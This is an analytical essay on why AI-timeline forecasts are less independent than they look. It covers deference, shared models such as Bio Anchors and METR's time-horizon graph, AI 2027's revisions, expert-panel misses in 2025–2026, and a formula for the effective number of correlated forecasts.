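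I doubt that this result carries over to timelines. Information in the game travelled at most two steps from its source, and each suggestion was a single short answer that was easy to attribute. Mobius and colleagues contrast their result with two laboratory studies where people could pass on only their current guess, without its source, and the data did fit double counting. They infer that the bias is probably stronger on the subjects people discuss most. AI timelines are one of those subjects, and people often pass on a median without saying where it came from. Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* urged people to name their sources, which would have added the source tags.

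### Reasons that hide deference

Forecasters who give reasons are harder to fit into any of these models, because a listener may trust the speaker more than the reasons. Suppose Ann tells Bob that the milestone is near because of a technical trend in how companies train AI systems. Bob can't tell whether the trend will continue, but he finds the argument convincing, partly because Ann is impressive. He repeats the forecast and the argument to Carol, who takes the forecast for Bob's independent impression, although he has added nothing to it. A commenter on Clarke's post calls this disguised testimony and thinks technical arguments nearly always involve some of it.

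The same commenter calls an extreme version "destructive" deference. A listener who expects someone else's estimate to be much better than their own may discard their own model and adopt the number. Their accuracy may improve, but they no longer know what the forecast depends on, so they can't work out how far to adjust it when new evidence arrives without asking the other person again. The commenter suggests keeping one's own impression separate from the final forecast, but concedes that the two tend to blend over time.

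A listener who understands every argument can still go wrong if the speaker shares only some of them. Suppose Omar knows five relevant facts, each of which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Two suggest that the milestone will arrive after 2035, and three suggest that it will arrive sooner. Omar expects a late arrival and mentions only the two facts that support it. A listener who starts at even odds and accepts both will give 84% to a date after 2035, whereas all five facts together support only 30%. Checking the two facts wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are true.

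Omar need not be dishonest, since people tend to remember and repeat the arguments that persuaded them. The commenter also asks how the listener came to be talking to this person. Someone who sought out a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, or for doubting it, had partly chosen which arguments to hear. It helps to ask a speaker for the best evidence against their own forecast, but only if they know it and are willing to give it.

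Reflexive rejection of outsiders, or "anti-deference", can also distort a group's forecasts. People who move away from a sceptic's view because of who holds it are treating the sceptic as wrong more often than right, which is a strong assumption. Someone whose opinions are worthless is still right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, and the proper response is to ignore them. Suppose a listener gives an event a 50% chance, and a sceptic who is right 60% of the time says it won't happen. The listener should move to 40%. A listener who reflexively moves the other way ends up at 60%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

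People with long timelines can make the same mistake about AI companies by treating every short forecast from a chief executive as sales talk. Over the 18 months that Todd scored, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, so anyone who dismissed their forecasts because of who made them would have discarded useful information. The commenter who raised reflexive rejection also worried that people concerned about AI risk may ignore relevant knowledge from cognitive scientists, electrical engineers and historians of technology because few of them belong to the same circles.

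It can be right to move away from a person's view, whether or not they are an outsider, because other people's forecasts already include their evidence. Suppose Ann says 70%, and Bob and Carol each separately combine her evidence with their own and say 84%. If Dan multiplies the three sets of odds, he gets almost 99%. But Ann's evidence is in all three forecasts, so he should count it once, which gives 93%. If Bob's and Carol's forecasts stay the same, a higher number from Ann should lower Dan's, because more of what Bob and Carol said came from her. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin note that rational people should often correct for copying in this way.

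Reflexive rejection involves no such correction, and it can add to the duplication. If most members of a community move their forecasts away from the same sceptic's, those forecasts all shift in the same direction for the same reason.

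## When many forecasts rest on one model

Forecasters who never copy one another's numbers can still all be wrong in the same direction if they use the same model. In the early 2020s that model was usually Cotra's Bio Anchors, which centred its forecast on the 2050s. By early 2026 most people who followed the subject expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and much of the difference from Bio Anchors came from one number in Cotra's calculation.

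### How Bio Anchors worked

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and how much developers could afford in each future year, then looked for the first year in which they could afford enough. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) to train.

Nobody knew how many calculations a transformative AI would take, so Cotra made five guesses from biology, the "anchors" in the name, and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One guess started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest, about 10⁴⁵, was the number of calculations done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. For that guess, Cotra counted only nematode worms because other animals added so little to the total.

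The amount of computation developers could afford depended on how much they would spend, how fast computation got cheaper, and algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the three growth rates together gives the growth in "effective" computation. Suppose a transformative AI needed a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3. If the affordable amount grows 3.6 times a year, developers could afford that system in about 22 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7 times a year, they could afford it in about 2032. Bio Anchors applied the same principle in much more detail and gave a later date.

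In 2023, Tom Davidson built a successor to Bio Anchors that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. When John Crox put Epoch AI's data into Davidson's model in 2025, its forecast moved to 2030. Both growth rates come from Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which drew on Crox's work.

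Cotra came close on spending and prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. The figure 3.6 appears twice in Alexander's account, with different meanings. Cotra and Davidson forecast total growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, including the 30% from algorithms, so they must have expected actual computation to grow by a factor of only about 2.8. Epoch found that actual computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall, and computation for the rest.

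Forecasters can reject Cotra's biological anchors and still inherit the mistake. If Ruth and Omar, the invented forecasters from earlier, each choose their own figure for the computation needed but borrow Cotra's growth rate, both of their forecasts will contain the same mistake.

| Forecaster | Increase needed over GPT-3 | Date if growth is 3.6 times a year | Date if growth is 10.7 times a year |
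|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 billion times | 2038 | 2030 |
| Omar | 100 trillion times | 2045 | 2034 |

Ruth and Omar disagree by a factor of ten thousand about what AI needs, and their forecast dates are seven years apart. But if the faster growth continues, Ruth's date is eight years too late and Omar's eleven. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't correct this error, and neither would adding a dozen more people who used the same growth rate.

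The 30% came from very little data. Hernandez and Brown (2020) had trained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the best system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 original, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought that progress on narrow benchmarks probably overstated progress towards transformative AI, and assumed a halving time about twice as long. Later research suggests that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

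Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", but people who knew only the median did not see this warning.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as powered flight went from impossible in 1900 to routine by 1920. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, finds no such shift by early 2026, because progress has kept following the growth in computation. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought in either case. That conclusion has held up. In 2024, researchers discovered that models do much better when they compute for longer before answering. Some of Yudkowsky's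 defenders count this as the sort of shift he meant, but Alexander thinks it was too small to explain why Cotra's forecast was off.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, described Bio Anchors as an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would continue. That assumption turned out not to matter much. The forecast of algorithmic progress failed instead. Nostalgebraist had pointed out, almost as an aside, that it depended on a single paper about image classifiers.

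Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for its core variables. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure and the mood of the time had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. The commenter suspected ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and thought that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, some other parameter would have changed to keep the date respectable. As evidence, the commenter pointed to Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median earlier, to 2040, when opinion was already shifting toward earlier dates. Cotra attributed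 the change mainly to thinking and talking with people, "rather than updates from events in the world".

Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, because there was no other study of that kind and even a generous reading of it would have given a date far too late. The trillion-fold example supports him. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it down, the meeting point would have moved only from 2042 to 2038. The commenter answered that the 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened the forecast, and none of them was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. That is a fair answer, since Cotra could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways. But it doesn't show that social pressure stopped Cotra from doing so, and the commenter conceded that this idea is very hard to disprove.

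If the commenter is even partly right, Bio Anchors forecast the 2050s partly because people like those who deferred to it found that date reasonable. When they took the report as evidence for the 2050s, they were partly deferring to their own views.

### The METR time horizon

By 2025 forecasters shared a new reference point, METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin calls METR's chart of these horizons perhaps the most-watched graph in AI. The horizon doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months after that. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model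 capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

Forecasters who choose different targets on this graph get different dates. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 27-hour horizon would grow to one working month (about 167 hours) in less than 10 months and to one working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months. But an error in the measurement would move both dates together. METR times people who are new to the software they work on, and Wiblin thinks that someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. If that were true for every task, every measured horizon would be ten times too long, and both dates would be a year later.

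The choice of tasks can also push the figure the other way. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research looked at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's, and had expected a factor of 4. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's.

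In the forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a critic welcomed METR's data but complained that people used the graph in place of other methods, such as surveys of experts or the record of failed AI predictions since the 1960s. The critic thought people neglected those methods because they mostly pointed to later dates. In another online exchange, two forecasters who disagreed about timelines accepted the graph as a test. One would have lengthened their timeline considerably if horizons fell behind the trend, and the other would have become very worried if they kept up with it. People who agree on a test will revise their timelines together when the result comes in, and if the test is faulty, they will all revise them in the wrong direction.

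The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also relied on the graph. The original December 2025 version of its forecasting model used METR's horizons to set how much effective computation automating coding would take. Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. The group added estimates based on coders' productivity and AI companies' revenue.

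### Was AI 2027 an independent forecast?

METR published the graph in March 2025, and AI 2027 came out a few weeks later. The AI 2027 team said the graph had not influenced them because they had formed their timelines and mostly finished writing before it appeared. Their records support this. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022 and moved to 2028 in February 2025, the month before the graph came out.

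The scenario did not draw on METR's graph, but one of the two forecasting methods that the team published with it extrapolated METR's time horizons. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2032 to 2031 partly because of those two methods. Some of the numbers that readers later quoted in support of the scenario therefore depended a good deal on the graph.

Many readers mistook 2027, the most likely year in AI 2027, for its median forecast. The medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the team published new medians at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared them with 2027 instead of the old medians, and so reported a much larger delay than had occurred.

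### Telling copying from shared evidence

When forecasts move together, the order in which people changed theirs can help show whether they copied one another. People reacting to a public event should change their forecasts soon after it, whoever else has spoken, while people who copy have to wait for somebody to speak. Their reasons also help, since someone who has examined the evidence can usually say what changed and by how much, and won't arrive at exactly the same number as everyone else. Another check is whether people outside the network, who read other things and talk to other colleagues, also changed their forecasts.

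All of these signs can mislead. The first person to move in public may be repeating what they heard in a private conversation, people may think of their reasons after adopting a number, and outsiders may have read the same report.

Lifland and Kokotajlo make a good test case because they have published their medians over several years, with notes on why the medians changed. The definitions of AGI vary a little from year to year.

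| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |

Kokotajlo moved first, and Lifland closed most of the gap between their forecasts. Lifland's 2060 median was roughly Holden Karnofsky's, and Lifland also assumed at the time that people drawn to AI safety leaned towards short timelines. The median dropped to 2050 after models beat the scores that Lifland and other forecasters had predicted on two benchmarks. Lifland could not remember exactly why it then fell to 2038, but suggested faster progress such as GPT-4 and "further digesting Ajeya's update". Lifland wrote that a later move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

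Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, whose move to 2028 came mainly from an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed, though Kokotajlo suspected that recent disappointments in AI training had made it easier to accept. Kokotajlo and Lifland were clearly responding to real evidence, since outsiders such as the superforecasters whom Todd scored had underestimated progress as well. They clearly also deferred to each other, and their notes don't show how much of their convergence came from evidence and how much from deference.

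### The gloom of autumn 2025

Many forecasts moved later during 2025. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the huge increase in reinforcement learning could have raised METR's time horizon to about 8 hours by then, but it had not. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jumps. Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt that month, agreed with the general direction, and settled on a forecast of the end of 2029. Lifland's median had already moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the team's model.

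The wider mood shifted further, and by October the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents "slop" and saying they needed another decade of work. Wiblin recalls that a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dominated industry discussion, and that people saw GPT-5 as a flop although it was exactly on trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and did not slow down.

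Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in response to evidence, because a testable prediction he had made turned out to be wrong. It is harder to say that people who became gloomy because of the interviews or GPT-5's reputation were responding to evidence, since the broadest measure of progress gave them no reason to be. Few of them recorded their expectations beforehand, so nobody can now check whether those expectations failed.

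### The reversal that winter

By December 2025 Karpathy was writing about a "powerful alien tool" because of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the model that autumn, and it could finish substantial programming projects on its own. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why timelines were getting longer, and it came out just as opinion was shifting the other way. Anyone who deferred to the video in January was adopting a view from October, when people were more pessimistic about AI progress.

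This episode looks the most like a shared response to evidence. Tens of thousands of programmers came to the same view within weeks by using the same product, and most of them had no stake in arguments about AI timelines. Businesses outside the network also changed their behaviour. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and the cost of renting an Nvidia chip from 2022 rose by half after December, although such chips normally get cheaper every year.

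Forecasters also gave detailed reasons, which differed. Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after running his own experiments in which AI systems did work that would take a person months. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, as he and Lifland reported in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By July Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year, which he thought was typical of the people he read.

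Programmers and customers had learned that AI agents were useful, but not when AI would be able to do everything. Wiblin still thought that the mid-2030s were possible, partly because AI remained poor at messy work. After two months of running a café in Stockholm, an AI system had spent $16,000 of its $18,000. The revenue and the programmers' reactions are independent evidence that agents were useful, but forecasters relied mostly on one another to work out what that implied for AGI.

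### November 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them expected it in 2027.

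Their biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that 5 November report, researchers with unusual access to the company estimated that its AI systems were improving about twice as fast as before. The researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

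Nearly everyone who cited the report had to take part of it on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders could judge METR's competence and honesty but could not check its reasons, so to that extent they were deferring in the strict sense when they updated.

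Cotra (2026) responded to METR's report the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra now works at METR but had neither worked on the report nor seen the redacted parts. The response thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments, and four days later Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own forecast. On 18 November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a strong move towards shorter timelines for anyone who takes the report "at face value". Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo had all previously worked from the Bio Anchors framework.

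The reasons behind the forecasts overlapped as much as the people making them. The six models that Lifland and colleagues used gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but most started from METR's estimate or from figures supplied by Anthropic and its staff. If METR had overestimated the acceleration, most of the six dates would be too early. Lifland and colleagues' earlier model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred. They responded mainly by looking for faults in that earlier model, which is reasonable if the measurement is sound.

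Published calculations by Cotra and Tadepalli also shared an assumption, that computation for experiments had grown at its usual rate. Cotra reasoned that if AI was doubling Anthropic's overall progress, it must be making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, tripling that rate by labour alone takes nine times as much labour. This seemed to fit the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls. Tadepalli had made a similar calculation, then noticed the shared assumption. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computation. In Cotra's simple model, doubling it would halve the labour needed, from nine times to four and a half.

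Some people on the edge of the network shortened their timelines too. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but he had just interviewed Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz, who also shortened his timeline, asked why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. One answer is that an outside check is better evidence than a company's own claim. Another is that people were waiting for a source they trusted, and then updated together because they all trusted the same one.

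Results from other companies offer the best outside check so far and point to a smaller effect. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best models instead of a model from late 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, far less than the polls at Anthropic suggested, and thinks Google DeepMind's results look more like OpenAI's. Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, or METR may have credited AI with a speed-up that came partly from extra computation. Anthropic redacted the part of the report containing the evidence that would help most to decide between these explanations.

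## How many independent forecasts there are

Most of the six models that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 started from the same measurement, so together they provided more evidence than one model but less than six independent models would. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of forecasts, which is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as precise as the average of the overlapping ones.

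### The formula

Suppose n people forecast the year of some milestone. Each person's error has variance s², so the squared error averages s². Any two people's errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, everyone misses by the same number of years in the same direction. A shared bias also raises r, because nobody knows its direction beforehand.

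The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which one person's error multiplies another's, each worth rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m independent forecasts has variance s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

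n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/r, however many people join. The table gives this number for 91 people, which is how many answered Clarke's survey, assuming that one person's forecast is typically off by ten years.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of forecasts | Most that any number of people could reach | Typical miss of the average |
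|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | No limit | 1.0 years |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 7.1 years |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how to combine sources with correlated errors. They concluded that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly, and the formula gives the same result. At a correlation of 0.3, the second forecaster raises the effective number of independent forecasts from 1 to 1.5, but the tenth raises it only from 2.6 to 2.7. Going from 91 forecasters to 1,000 adds less than 0.1.

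*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses Clemen and Winkler's result to consider what one more expert adds, which depends heavily on who the expert is. Suppose the 91 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, making them worth about two independent forecasts. Another person like them adds about 0.0002 of a forecast. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs raises the total to three, provided the outsider's forecast gets a third of the weight. If it gets only 1/92 of the weight, the total hardly changes. An outsider whose errors have twice the variance still adds half a forecast, whether that outsider expects AI sooner or later than the group does.

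*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen 1987) studies experts who share some of their information. Suppose each of the 91 people has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, three that everyone has and seven that nobody else has. Their errors then have a correlation of 3/10, and their average is worth only 3.3 independent forecasts because it counts the three common pieces 91 times. But the group has 640 different pieces of evidence, and someone who saw them all and counted each once would have a forecast worth 64 independent ones. The formula therefore limits what a newcomer can learn from people's medians, but they could learn far more from the evidence itself. Pooling the evidence would not help with an error that affects all 640 pieces, such as a mistaken belief that current methods will keep improving.

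### When people copy outright

Suppose four forecasters work independently and everyone else copies one of them, so that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the community hold the four forecasts. The community's average weights each forecast by its share. If each forecast has variance s², the average has variance s² × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.30s². The effective number of independent forecasts is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. With these shares, it is the same whether the community has a hundred members or ten thousand.

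A newcomer who knew who had copied whom could weight the four sources equally and get the full benefit of four independent forecasts. Knowing this helps more when the copying is more uneven. If Clarke's guess of ten sources were right, the community would have the equivalent of ten independent forecasts if the sources were equally popular, but only 3.1 if one had 55% of the followers and the others had 5% each.

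The sources may also share errors. If the four forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent forecasts drops from 3.3 to just under 2. This is closer to the situation in Clarke's survey, where some of the most popular sources had worked from the same Bio Anchors framework.

### Similar opinions and shared errors

The effective number of forecasts falls when their errors share a cause, not simply when the forecasts agree. Ten astronomers who separately calculate the time of tomorrow's sunrise will agree almost exactly, but their tiny errors may be unrelated. In the example about Cotra's growth rate, Ruth and Omar had dates seven years apart, but both were too late for the same reason.

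The spread of people's medians also isn't enough to work out how many independent forecasts there are. Suppose the medians of 91 forecasters have a standard deviation of five years. We would expect that spread if each person typically misses by five years and their errors are independent, in which case the average will probably be within a year of the truth. We would expect the same spread if each typically misses by ten years and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, but then the average will typically miss by almost nine years.

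Telling the cases apart requires knowing the forecasts' errors, which nobody will know until AGI arrives. Even then there will be only one outcome, and estimating how correlated the errors are takes many. The best substitute is to look at questions about AI that resolve within a few years.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts gave 2050 as their median for AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

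One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. In the October 2026 scoring described earlier, Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. A larger group, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, was even further off. In December 2024 their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

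| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
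| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to a problem of the Millennium Prize kind | AI researchers about 2054 | September 2026 |

The programming figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter there pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, which makes the result less solid than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

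People who followed AI closely also underestimated its progress. Todd, a LEAP panellist who was more optimistic than most of the others, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that AI's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

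The FrontierMath forecasts give a rough sense of how widely the LEAP experts shared this error. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the forecasts of the other 77% were already too low by September 2026. If the experts had erred independently, with each equally likely to be too high or too low, about half would have been too low.

The panel's own estimates of its uncertainty would not have revealed this. Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to the uncertainty each person expressed and 51% to disagreement between people. If the experts had judged their uncertainty correctly, that much disagreement would mean their errors were nearly independent, because people with strongly shared errors disagree less. The average forecast of 339 experts would then typically miss by about an eighteenth as much as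 one expert's forecast. The FrontierMath result suggests instead that the experts were overconfident and shared much of the error they had failed to allow for.

An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by the time it was published. On three AI benchmarks and on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Across the 38 questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but no more accurate than simply extending past trends.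 Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share.

The tournament's forecasters shared the error of expecting too much progress on climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to collect at least 0.3 million tonnes a year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

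### Forecasters who missed in other directions

Some groups forecast AI progress much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast results for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research, too high on one software benchmark (they forecast 88%, and the result was 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62%, and the result was 82%). Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

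AI 2027 missed in the opposite direction from the LEAP panel, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was slower than in their scenario. Forecasters whose errors tend to offset one another count for more together than the same number of independent forecasters. In the formula, two people whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent forecasts. Combining the two groups would have helped with benchmarks but not with revenue, which both AI 2027 and the LEAP superforecasters underestimated. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

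### Why people missed together

Forecasters who don't copy each other can still make the same error if a questionnaire gives them all the same wrong starting point. The 421 forecasters were shown $4.7 billion as the current combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. Epoch estimates that the real starting point was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $14 billion from the outdated figure and about $19 billion from the better one. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, so the starting figure explains only part of the error. LEAP had a similar problem with the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. It showed its panellists a baseline of 2%, but the estimate in a later version of the same research was about 4%.

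The wording of a question can also shift many forecasts in the same direction. AI Impacts ran the December 2024 survey of researchers and, according to its *FAQ*, earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the 2023 answers. Researchers who gave the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people had a median of 20 years. Other researchers, who gave the probability that this would happen within 20 years, had a median of 30%. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median for a 50% chance was 70 years. Respondents who had never met would have erred in the same direction because they had answered the same version of the question.

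*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that researchers optimistic about AI are more likely to take part. Such optimism should have made the surveys' dates too early, but the 2054 estimate for mathematics was 28 years too late, so something else had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

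Todd's account of these mistakes suggests a possible explanation. In early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also treated an improvement from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although it is as large as one from 10% to 20% on the scale where progress is steady. Other people could easily have made both mistakes independently.

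These common causes also make forecasters' scores weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. AI systems' scores in mathematics and programming, task lengths and company revenue all rose partly because AI progress had sped up. The formula for overlapping forecasts also applies to overlapping questions. If forecasters' errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the ten questions provide less evidence than two independent tests.

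It is also unclear how much errors about 2026 carry over to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean for progress towards human-level AI. If either is right, many people with timelines like the other's share an error that no benchmark result would expose. The errors about 2026 show only that large groups of forecasters, including well-informed ones, can miss in the same direction at the same time.

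### Whether a follower's opinion adds anything

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts side with each can mislead if those experts take their opinions from someone else. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a mass of followers who adopt the shared opinions of a small elite. Hearing the same view from a hundred such followers should not make it more credible. The same goes for a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

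These examples depend on discrimination, meaning the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose Ann forecasts that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2035, and forecasts like hers are right 70% of the time. A listener who starts at even odds moves to 70%. The listener then learns that Bob agrees. The strength of this new evidence is the chance that Bob would agree if Ann were right, divided by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong. If Bob accepts everything she says, both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 70%.

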